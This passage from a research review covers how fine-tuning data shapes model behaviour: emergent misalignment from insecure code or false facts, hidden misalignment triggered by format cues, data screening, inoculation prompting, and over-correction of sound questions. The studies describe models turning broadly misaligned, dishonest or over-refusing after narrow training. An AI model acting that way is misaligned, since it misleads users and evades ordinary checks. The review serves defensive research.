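But they draw their conclusions from the comparison with the untuned model, and Llama's results show how misleading that can be. They also describe the improvement from cutting bad data from 50% to 1% as marginal. If such a large cut makes so little difference, either the harm levels off after very few examples or the clean instructions cause much of it. A comparison with the 0% control would help decide between these explanations. This is also not an independent replication, because the two studies share several authors, a laboratory and most of their method.

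Even harmless fine-tuning can produce answers that a judge marks as misaligned. *Position* (2026) reports a rate of 5.9% after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones, about the same as the 4.0% another team found for deliberately misaligned code. A good control should therefore differ from the bad data only in its lack of errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct and a harmful answer, and raises the fraction of harmful answers by substituting them for correct ones, so the questions and the size of the dataset stay the same.

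Chance differences between training runs also affect the results. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models twice on insecure code. Only two became more misaligned than copies trained on secure code in both runs, and three more did so in only one run. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* gives a single score for each mixture, with no spread between runs.

Measured misalignment rates also depend on the questions and the judge. The eight questions that most researchers take from Betley's original study produced a misalignment rate of 20%, while the 48 that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance produced 6%. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score the same 100 answers, the models agreed only moderately. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that rates also depend on the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. In *Aligned Data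 Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), absolute rates changed across cut-offs from 50 to 90, but the difference between models before and after fine-tuning kept the same pattern. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than thresholds for the amount of incorrect data taken from several studies.

This evidence makes it plausible that about a hundred pieces of bad medical advice can make a small model less honest on one test, but it doesn't support 1% as a general limit. Most of the bad answers in these experiments were also deliberately bad. With ordinary human-written data, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. The experiments with low fractions of bad data didn't measure invented facts, accepted false premises or miscalibrated answers. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*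 found that models became less willing to admit that a question had no known answer, but only after training on entirely bad data.

### Repair with a few hundred good examples

A developer who discovers the problem after training may be able to correct it with a small amount of correct data. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which represented a single ambiguous answer. The paper gives the number of secure examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

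The repair was less complete than those scores indicate. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours were still above their original level after 180 steps. Health advice mostly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading beyond code, but the model repaired with it still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

### What general tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether dilution and later benign training remove misalignment or only hide it from the usual questions. They trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat in various proportions. They then asked the models Betley's eight questions, both in their standard form and with an added instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The instruction made the prompt look a little like the insecure examples.

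| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the standard questions, even a dataset that was 90% insecure code seemed almost harmless. With the Python format, cutting the insecure share from 90% to 20% barely reduced GPT-4o's misalignment, and some remained at 5%. These averages cover at least three training runs per mixture. On some individual questions, though, misaligned answers were most common at an intermediate share of insecure code and rarer above it. This pattern held across six runs, so those questions have no single threshold.

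The cue doesn't have to involve code. In another experiment, the training data mixed recipes for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient with safe recipes for other food. When the poisonous recipes made up 20% of the 6,000 recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions and did as well as before on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user said the same about a road trip.

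Dilution doesn't always work, even on general questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) mixed ordinary chat with bad financial, medical and sports advice, and misalignment fell slightly at best. Bad advice answers everyday questions, so it is harder for a model to distinguish from the clean chat than code is. This may also be why Wang and colleagues saw misalignment at a lower fraction of incorrect data for health advice than for code.

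Training on benign data after the bad data reduced misalignment much more than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. With the Python format, 0.41% of its answers were then misaligned, or roughly ten in 2,400. The untuned model gave none, so some misalignment remained, but a mixture that was four-fifths benign left a rate of 22.3%. The order of training seems to matter a great deal, which supports Wang and colleagues' advice to check most carefully the data used last in training.

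Wang and colleagues did not test their repaired models with cues like these, so their few hundred good examples may have left problems that the general prompts did not reveal. A developer who suspects a particular batch of examples should test the model on new prompts with the same subject and format as that batch.

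## Can harmful examples be found before training?

Testing a finished model reveals a bad batch of examples only after the developer has paid to train on it. Screening the examples beforehand would be cheaper if it worked. Developers have four main ways to do it:

- a content classifier, a model trained to sort text into fixed categories such as safe and unsafe;
- a model judge, which is a general assistant told to read each example and rate it for a stated fault;
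- fact-checking, which compares each claim with reference documents;
- the model's own activations, recorded while it processes the examples.

Only the activation-based method depends on the model that the developer is about to train. The other methods rate a target the same regardless of whether that model has already learned the target's claim or something that contradicts it.

### Text filters and false facts

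Villegas-Suarez and colleagues checked 400 answers from each of the false-fact datasets that had misaligned their models, using Meta's Llama Guard 4 as a classifier and GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100 and flagged it at 60 or above.

| Training data | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| False facts (highest of 14 datasets) | 2.25% | 1.25% |
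| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |

Both filters caught most of the openly harmful advice and almost none of the false facts. But they were used to detect harm, and a claim that Remain won the Brexit referendum isn't harmful in itself. GPT-4o might have caught the error if the researchers had asked it to look for errors.

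Llama Guard's flags depended on the subject of an answer as well as its harm, which would be a serious problem when bad examples are rare. If 100 of 10,000 medical answers were bad, Llama Guard would, at these rates, flag about 76 of the bad answers and 1,800 of the good ones, so only 4% of its flags would be right.

Fact-checking should easily catch the false Brexit answers, since any encyclopedia gives the referendum result. It would reject both the "instructed" and "immersive" versions, although the instructed one did more damage to behaviour on other subjects. But it would pass the true but unfamiliar facts considered harmful under the guessing view.

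Some data has no visible fault. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on text that people and models had screened for any apparent link to Ronald Reagan. The share of answers naming him as the model's favourite leader rose from 9% to 98%. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything wrong with the data.

Their alternative averages the model's activations over the dataset, then adds that average to its activations while it answers test questions. This took roughly a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning. It predicted a rise for Reagan, but only to 22%. For New York City it predicted a rise from 76% to 83%, but training cut the figure to 3%. They reported the best result from a range of strengths for the added average, and a developer might not be able to choose that strength in advance. These tests concerned preferences and safety, so they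 provide little evidence about invented facts.

### Projecting examples onto a persona vector

Only after training can a developer measure how far a model has moved along a persona vector, so Chen, Arditi and colleagues also proposed a score that estimates the movement from the data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the score for one example as

$$s_i = v^\top\bigl[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\bigr]$$

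where $v$ is the persona vector, $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the target, and $y_i'$ is the answer that the model gives before training. The activations $a$ come from the same layer as the vector. Averaging the scores gives a figure for the whole dataset.

Subtracting the projection of the model's own answer matters because some prompts produce a high projection whatever the target is. If a target projects at 5.0 on the hallucination vector and the model's own answer projects at 4.6, the score is only 0.4, because the model already answers in much the same way. A target at 3.0 scores 2.5 if the model's own answer is at 0.5, so training on it should change the model more despite its lower projection.

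Kowal and colleagues show that the projection score is a rough version of an influence function, a standard estimate of how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. A full influence function also accounts for how the weights interact across the training data. Leaving those terms out makes the projection score about eight times faster. An even simpler version, Vector Filter, also drops the model's own answer and uses only the target's projection.

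The researchers tested these methods by mixing good and bad examples in equal parts, removing those that scored highest for a trait, and retraining the model. Projection worked well on bad medical advice and misaligned opinions, where it was better than ordinary influence functions at finding the examples that made Qwen2.5-7B "evil". It was much less reliable on mathematical mistakes, and the simpler version sometimes failed completely. This is discouraging for screening out factual errors, because mathematical mistakes are more like ordinary false claims than malicious opinions are. However, the tests measured evil and sycophancy, and projection might do better with hallucination.

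Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did use a hallucination vector on their false-fact data. They subtracted the projection of a matching dataset of true answers rather than that of the model's own answers. Both false versions projected higher than the true one on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, with the largest difference on hallucination. Projection therefore detected falsehood that the harm filters had missed. But the instructed and immersive versions had similar scores, apart from the difference in sycophancy described earlier, so projection didn't clearly identify which would do more harm.

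In their graded data, the dishonesty projection generally rose within each subject as the answers got worse, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. Across all twenty datasets, however, its correlation with the misalignment that followed training was only 0.05, because the subjects started from different baselines. The machiavellianism projection had a higher correlation, at 0.78. The worst sports answers still projected below zero on dishonesty, so a single cut-off would have let them through. These were plain projections, and subtracting those of the model's own answers might have removed some of the differences between subjects.

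### Filtering real chat data

Kowal and colleagues also filtered OASST1, the crowdsourced conversations that Becker and colleagues had used. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Filtering therefore lowered the evil score by 1.5 points, but the trait was rare even without it, and some of the difference may come from training on a twentieth of the data.

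Model judges have had mixed results on real data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked leading models to read a dataset and predict whether training on it would make a given failure more common. The 16 failures included hallucination and concealing uncertainty. An increase counted only if it was larger than harmless fine-tuning would cause. The models' AUROC, the chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one, was between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5.

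A more elaborate system reached 0.80:

1. One model searches the dataset and writes a report on anything that might corrupt the trained model.
2. Another reads the report and scores how consistently the data pushes towards each failure.
3. A regression combines those scores with how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs and how often the target model already shows it.

The system's Brier score was 0.134. The failure became more common in about 22% of test cases, so always predicting 22% would have scored 0.173. The regression relied mainly on the highest score for any failure, so the system is better suited to spotting a dataset that worsens a model's behavior generally than to predicting hallucination in particular. None of the test datasets had been built to teach hallucination.

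Chen, Lee and colleagues then filtered 1,000 conversations from the public dataset UltraChat, all of which had passed OpenAI's check for fine-tuning data. A judge that saw the forecasts removed examples before training. Training on the data it kept added the least misalignment on multiple-choice questions for three of four models, and tied with an ordinary judge on the fourth. The results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random.

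The benefit was also uncertain in open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1. Misalignment rose by 0.09 after filtering with the forecast-guided judge, 0.12 with the ordinary judge and 0.13 with no filtering, and the error bars for the forecast-guided and unfiltered versions overlapped. Keeping a random half of the data gave the largest rise, 0.21, which suggests that chance explains part of these differences. The multiple-choice figure averages 15 kinds of failure, so it doesn't show whether hallucination fell.

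### Adding an instruction that explains the fault

A developer who can't find the bad examples, or needs to keep them, can try to limit what the model learns from them. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training prompts, and leaves it out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant."

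With an instruction $s$, the training loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t}).$$

If a bad token has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction, its loss is 4.6. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.5, the loss starts at 0.7. The model then has less to learn, and training can link the bad answer to the instruction instead of changing the model's general behavior.

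Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. The "malicious" instruction greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on three datasets, including one of insecure code. An instruction of similar length that mentioned writing code, but not errors, had no such effect.

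However, the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, which is a serious limitation for factual data. An instruction about malice might stop false Brexit answers from making the model dishonest elsewhere, but the model might still say that Remain won. Stopping the model from inventing facts would probably require an instruction to invent them during training. The misalignment tests measured harmful answers, so they don't show whether that would work.

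The instruction also has to bring out the trait, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such prompts often failed to, possibly because the untrained model refused to comply. It cites earlier work in which prompts that brought out the trait more strongly also protected better.

Even when an instruction used in training stops a model from showing a behaviour by default, some prompts can still elicit it. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could bring back broad misalignment, though that line had not appeared in training. Dubiński and colleagues experimented with data that led models to identify as Hitler. Inoculated models never did so by default, but they did so 90% of the time when the prompt included the training instruction again.

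### Steering during training

A developer can also supply the unwanted trait directly, by adding its persona vector to the model's activations during training:

$$\tilde{a} = a + c\,v$$

where $c$ sets the strength. The added vector already moves the model towards the trait, so training has less reason to build the trait into the weights. The developer removes the vector afterwards. This is called preventative steering, and there is a direct test of it on hallucination.

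Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its knowledge cutoff, each worded 20 ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the facts, so some may have been wrong. The training made the model hallucinate more on other questions, as the guessing view predicts. The table shows the trade-offs of bringing the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20 out of 100.

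| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, hallucination still raised | 93% |
| Steering during training | 79% |
| Subtracting the vector when the model is in use | 37% |

Steering during training preserved general knowledge but prevented the model from learning roughly one in seven of the facts it would otherwise have learned. On clean medical data, steering lowered the hallucination score below its starting level, to nearly zero, with little effect on general knowledge. A developer might therefore use it without knowing which examples are bad. The hallucination score came from only 20 questions, each answered ten times, and Chen and Arditi didn't report whether the steered model declined more questions it could have answered.

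In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) had much less success with data designed to teach hallucination. At the highest steering strength, the models still scored high on hallucination, and their responses to harmful requests changed sharply.

| Model | Hallucination score at full strength | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, full strength |
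|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The effect may be weaker because Tang and colleagues steered one layer while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, because the data was more extreme, or both. The change in refusals was mostly welcome, and it may have partly undone damage from the hallucination data. But it was a side effect, and with the sycophancy vector, harmful requests to Llama succeeded slightly more often (11.9% against 8.2%). Each figure comes from a single training run.

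### What each method costs and misses

| Method | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | One pass of a classifier over each example | False claims that aren't harmful; it also flags good advice |
| Model judge | One or more model calls per example | Faults it wasn't told to look for, or that leave no trace in the text |
| Fact-checking | A search and a judgement for every claim | True facts that the model doesn't know |
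| Projection score | 142 seconds per 1,000 examples; 57 for the simpler version | Traits without a vector; often mistakes in mathematics |
| Influence function | About 1,160 seconds per 1,000 examples, plus a heavy initial calculation | Behaviour that the developer hasn't thought to test |
| Inoculation prompting | One added instruction | The narrow fault itself; behaviour that similar prompts bring back |
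| Steering during training | A persona vector and trial runs to set the strength | Some new facts go unlearned, and refusals change |

At the speeds measured in Kowal and colleagues' test, processing a million examples would take about 16 hours with the simpler projection, 39 hours with the full score and nearly two weeks with influence functions.

Fact-checking can identify false claims directly, but checking every claim in a large dataset takes a lot of work. Within a subject, the dishonesty projection tended to be higher for examples that were more wrong, so a developer could rank each subject's examples by their projection and fact-check the highest-scoring ones. None of these studies tried combining the two methods, and the projection did poorly on mathematics, so it would be safer to test the ranking first on a small sample whose errors are already known.

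## Can examples teach a model to reject false premises?

A fact-checker that reads only the target can miss a false premise in the prompt. If the prompt is "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" and the target is "1998", the date is right for Google, but the question names the wrong founder. A curator who finds this example can delete it, which leaves one fewer training example that accepts a false premise, or can add examples that correct false premises, with targets such as "Zuckerberg started Facebook, not Google."

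Deleting training responses that accept a false premise removes bad demonstrations without supplying good ones, so the model may still answer every question as if its premise were true. Adding responses that correct the premise shows the model what to do, but it may also teach the model to object to sound questions. Almost all the evidence is about adding corrections. None of the fine-tuning experiments described below deletes the responses that accept a false premise without changing anything else.

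### Questions with a sound twin

In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, and it answered yes. When asked whether tigers lay eggs, it answered no. The researchers concluded that models already have most of the knowledge they need to reject false premises, and that a few examples might be enough to make them use it.

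Twenty annotators wrote the FalseQA dataset of 2,365 question pairs to test this. For each false-premise question, an annotator explained what was wrong with it, then changed as few words as possible to remove the false premise. For example, "List a software that is developed by Edison" became the same request about Bill Gates. Because the two versions are so alike, a model can't tell them apart from odd wording alone.

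Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned MACAW-11B, an 11-billion-parameter question-answering model, to label each question as tricky or sound, then explain the problem if it was tricky or answer it if it was sound. In some runs they mixed in ordinary school science questions. The figures below for the sound questions paired with tricky ones are calculated from the reported recall and accuracy.

| Training | False premises caught | Sound twins wrongly flagged | Science questions wrongly flagged | Quality of science answers |
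|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | about 1% | 0% | 54.5 |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | about 23% | 23.9% | 24.2 |
| 256 pairs, plus science questions | 72.1% | about 16% | 1.8% | 30.6 |
| 1,187 pairs | 88.8% | about 15% | 12.6% | 32.2 |
| 1,187 pairs, plus science questions | 85.6% | about 12% | 1.4% | 48.6 |

(Answer quality is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.)

Fine-tuning on only 256 pairs raised the share of false premises the model caught from one in eleven to four in five. But the model also wrongly flagged nearly a quarter of ordinary science questions as tricky. Adding science questions to the training data almost eliminated these false alarms, though even the best version answered science questions worse than the model did before fine-tuning.

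With the full training set, mixing in science questions cut false alarms on the science test from 12.6% to 1.4%, but on sound twins only from about 15% to 12%. The added questions came from the same collection as the science test, so the model may have learned to recognise such questions as safe without getting much better at checking premises.

The models behind these results are now outdated. Hu and colleagues noted at the time that ChatGPT already handled such questions well. MACAW also sometimes lacked the knowledge it needed, since before training it answered "Yes" when asked whether tigers lay eggs.

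### When the sound questions are about something else

A recent attempt to repeat this method shows that it can go badly wrong. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Cancer-Myth, a set of patient questions built around common misconceptions. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 95% of the answers to false-premise questions got the lowest score, usually because they ignored the mistake. Afterwards, 89% got one of the top two scores.

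The trained model also flagged a mistake in every valid cancer question, though it had answered all of them normally before training.

A likely reason is the choice of sound examples. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its sound questions, so Wang and colleagues took their sound examples from the same school science collection that Hu and colleagues used. Every cancer question in the training data therefore had a false premise, and the model could do well in training by rejecting every question about cancer. A curator who adds corrections about a subject should also add sound questions about it, preferably ones that closely match the false-premise questions except for the premise.

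Matching the subject isn't always enough. Wang and colleagues also used the recipe on CREPE, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. This time the share of false premises the model clearly corrected fell from 20% to 13%, and the share of sound questions it answered normally fell from 97% to 92%. Hu and colleagues point out that judging the premises in such questions often takes expert knowledge. Examples can prompt a model to use knowledge it already has, such as facts about tigers, but they can't give it a general knowledge of particle physics. On the guessing view, correcting a premise the model can't judge may even do harm, because it teaches the model to reject premises by guesswork. The test curators use to find unknown facts in targets would be worth applying to the premises in prompts too.

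### Training on things that don't exist

Training examples can avoid the problem of what a model can judge by using terms that no model could have learned. In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) wrote questions that pair a real term with an invented one, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology". They checked the invented terms against three search engines and a large collection of pretraining text, and kept 676 of them. The target answers in their dataset, HypoTermInstruct, explain the real term and state that the other is unknown.

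Larger models wrote these target answers after being told what the answers should admit. One of them, Llama 3.1 405B, passed only 20.66% of the researchers' test on invented terms without such help, though this was the best result among 15 models. To pass, an answer must cover both the real term and the invented one, acknowledge that the invented one doesn't exist, and not deny that the real one does.

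The experiment is unusually well controlled. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel trained two small models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, on about 69,000 ordinary examples. They then repeated each run with identical settings, but replaced 8,961 of the examples with the same number from HypoTermInstruct. They did this for each version with 100 random combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings, which gave 400 pairs of runs. The table shows the median change in score, in points, across each version's 100 pairs.

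| Model | Invented terms | Supported claims in biographies | General knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The same examples worked well on Gemma but hardly at all on Llama. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that Gemma learned the behaviour with a small change near its output, while Llama had to change much more of its processing. That is plausible but hard to confirm with only two model families. The learning rates also varied a thousandfold, so Llama may be able to learn more with good settings than it did in a typical run.

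On questions about real terms, the trained models explicitly admitted ignorance 0.1 to 1.8 points more often, but they ignored the terms altogether 1.7 to 5.2 points less often, so they were not simply refusing more. The drop in safety was statistically significant only for the base models, which had no prior safety training.

Training on HypoTermInstruct helped only slightly on other tasks. The gain on biographies was consistent but always under one point. In one hand-picked case, two paired models both wrongly called the singer Liam Payne an actor, but only the control also invented an acting career for him. The researchers also report that the direction for uncertainty in the model's activations is nearly at right angles to those for knowledge and safety. They take this as a sign that a model can learn this humility without losing either. This is weak evidence, because almost any two unrelated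 directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

Most false premises also don't contain an unfamiliar name as a clue. The question about tigers' eggs uses only familiar words, so the model has to detect that the combination is wrong.

### Why admitting ignorance carries over poorly

Becker and colleagues tested both kinds of question on the same models with the UnknownBench benchmark. It has three parts: the FalseQA questions, questions about invented concepts, and real questions with a noun replaced by an invented one. Half of the questions in each part are sound, and the benchmark measures how often a model refuses.

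They compared ordinary SFT with Recall Rewrite, which cuts claims that the base model can't recall and turns some targets into abstentions. They report precision $P$ (the share of refusals that were right) and recall $R$ (the share of bad questions that the model refused). With equal numbers of bad and sound questions, the share of sound questions refused is

$$R \times \frac{1-P}{P}.$$

For ordinary SFT on false premises, that is 56.6% × 0.169 / 0.831, or 11.5%. The same formula gives the other figures for sound questions below.

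| Question type | Bad questions refused: ordinary SFT | Bad questions refused: Recall Rewrite | Sound questions refused: ordinary SFT | Sound questions refused: Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 56.6% | 64.1% | 11.5% | 22.5% |
| Invented concepts | 43.9% | 66.3% | 11.7% | 26.6% |
| A noun swapped for an invented one | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24.2% | 47.3% |

On invented concepts, Recall Rewrite added more correct refusals than wrong ones, and its F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.4 to 68.8. On false premises, correct refusals rose by 7.5 points and wrong ones by 11. Precision fell from 83.1% to 74.0%, and accuracy from 72.6% to 70.8%. F1 still rose slightly, from 67.4 to 68.7, because it doesn't count the sound questions a model answers.

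The difference makes sense because Recall Rewrite looks for gaps in the model's knowledge, and models often accept false premises for other reasons. The method also checks only the claims that a target adds to the prompt, so it misses false assumptions already in the question. The benchmark counts refusals, so it can't show whether a model told the user what was wrong, which is usually more helpful than refusing.

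### How common false premises are

Whether a method is worth using depends on how often users ask questions with false premises. Let $p$ be the share of questions with one, $g$ the points gained on those questions and $l$ the points lost on sound ones. The overall change is

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,l.$$

If 5% of questions have a false premise, a gain of 30 points on them is worth 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points overall. A loss of only 3 points on the rest costs 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, so the model gets worse by 1.35 points. The two effects cancel when

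$$p = \frac{l}{g+l} = \frac{3}{33} \approx 9.1\%.$$

Wang and colleagues read 100 questions that people had asked ChatGPT and judged that about 13 had a false premise. At 13%, the same trade gives a net gain of 1.3 points. But with a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%, and the annotators had discarded questions that took expertise to judge. The share is probably higher in fields such as medicine, where users know less.

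By this measure, Recall Rewrite would do more good than harm only if more than about 60% of questions had false premises. For Hu and colleagues' best version of MACAW, the break-even share is under 2% if the sound questions resemble the school science questions and about 13% if they resemble the sound twins. The formula also gives all errors equal weight, but someone with cancer might prefer several needless corrections to having one dangerous belief confirmed.

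### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Most of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested change the prompt rather than the model's weights, but the pattern was much the same as with fine-tuning. Across four question sets and models from five families, methods that caught more false premises nearly always handled sound questions worse. The results below are for Gemini 3 Flash on cancer questions, without supporting documents.

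| Method | False premise clearly corrected | Sound question answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question as it is | 29% | 100% |
| First ask the model whether the question contains a false assumption | 92% | 5% |
| Prompt tuned on false-premise questions | 97% | 21% |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% |

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to fact-checking. When they gave Gemini the premises one at a time, it correctly rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. It seems to reject whatever it can't confirm. On simpler questions built from a public database of facts, it accepted 74% of the true premises, so the bias is weaker where the model knows more. (For the cancer questions, the researchers wrote out the true premises themselves and relied on the dataset's labels for their truth.)

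They conclude that when 13% of questions contain false premises, asking the question unchanged works best overall. On the cancer questions, though, the prompt tuned on both sound and false-premise questions does about as well. Each averages about 4.65 out of 5 across the different ways of supplying evidence. As with the added science questions, including sound questions in the tuning removed most of the damage but also much of the gain.

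Other results suggest that a model can get better at both supporting true claims and challenging false ones. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 true and false claims into requests of increasing insistence, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. They compared how models responded with and without writing out their reasoning first. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash supported 82.8% of the true claims, up from 70.4%, and challenged 73.2% of the false ones, up from 71.6%. GPT-OSS 20B also improved on both. Qwen 3 8B showed the familiar trade-off, gaining 12.5 points on false claims and losing 7 on true ones.

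Even with reasoning, these 2025 models left 26–42% of the false claims unchallenged, and 37–70% when the user demanded an article supporting the claim. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 failures by two of the models and found that in 57% the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning before supporting the claim anyway. In about 12% it made up evidence. For failures where the model expressed doubt, training examples that follow doubt with a challenge to the claim may help more than examples that teach further facts.

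### A change of tone

Target responses can also make a model more likely to accept false beliefs, even if they add no false claims. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 message pairs from real conversations and had the assistant's replies rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. They fine-tuned five models on these replies, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, then tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

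The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, apart from a drop for the smallest model on one test, so the warm models had probably kept their factual knowledge.

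To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same replies in a cold, direct style and trained two of the models on them. These models made between 3 points more and 13 points fewer errors than the originals. Asking the original models to be warm also raised their error rates, though less consistently. The warm tone therefore seems to have caused the extra errors. If the warm rewrites preserved the content of the replies, fact-checking them would have found few problems, although some may have softened a correction.

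A belief stated openly, such as "I think the answer is London", is easier to spot than an assumption buried in a question. Even so, the comparison of warm and cold replies is the closest these studies come to testing removal, because it changes how existing targets treat the user without adding new questions. A direct test would start from a dataset of real conversations. If 13% of its prompts had false premises, about 1,300 of every 10,000 examples would contain one. Researchers could delete the examples whose targets accept the false premise from one copy of the dataset, delete the same number of other examples from a second copy, and keep the tone of the two copies similar. They would then need to test the models trained on them on sound questions as well as ones with false premises.

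## Can examples make confidence match accuracy?

A model that is uncertain who added the Eiffel Tower's arches can express this in three ways. It can spread its probability over several architects, name one and add "I'm about 40% sure", or abstain. Fine-tuning data can change one of these signals without changing the others. An "I don't know" target trains the model to abstain but not to state a confidence level. A target that names the architect, Sauvestre, makes the model more likely to write his name, but doesn't train it to state how confident it is in that answer.

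### Before and after instruction tuning

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the tuned versions were 3.7 percentage points more accurate, but their average ECE rose by 13.1 points, from 0.06 to 0.19. These figures are for plain prompts. Using the chat format that tuned models normally run in, which separates the user's turn from the assistant's, raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. In that format, Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.42, roughly what a model would score if it were certain of every answer.

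The researchers then asked each model how confident it was in each of the four options, one at a time. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to "true" when asked if the option was correct, a percentage it stated, and a phrase it chose on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

| Measure of confidence | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
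|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen answer | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Chosen phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The lower rows aren't directly comparable with the top one, because three of the four options are always wrong. A model that claimed 90% confidence in every option would have an ECE of 0.65. But every measure got worse after tuning. The errors were also toward overconfidence. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, since only one can be right, but in the chat format the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the measure.

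Part of the overconfidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's, average confidence in the same answer fell by 16 points when measured by the probability of "true", 18 by stated percentages and 27 by phrases. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that a model is more confident in an answer it appears to have produced. SFT data might add to this, because developers choose nearly every answer in the assistant's turn as a good example. A developer can use the finding without retraining the model, by presenting the model's answer as the user's and then asking the model for its confidence.

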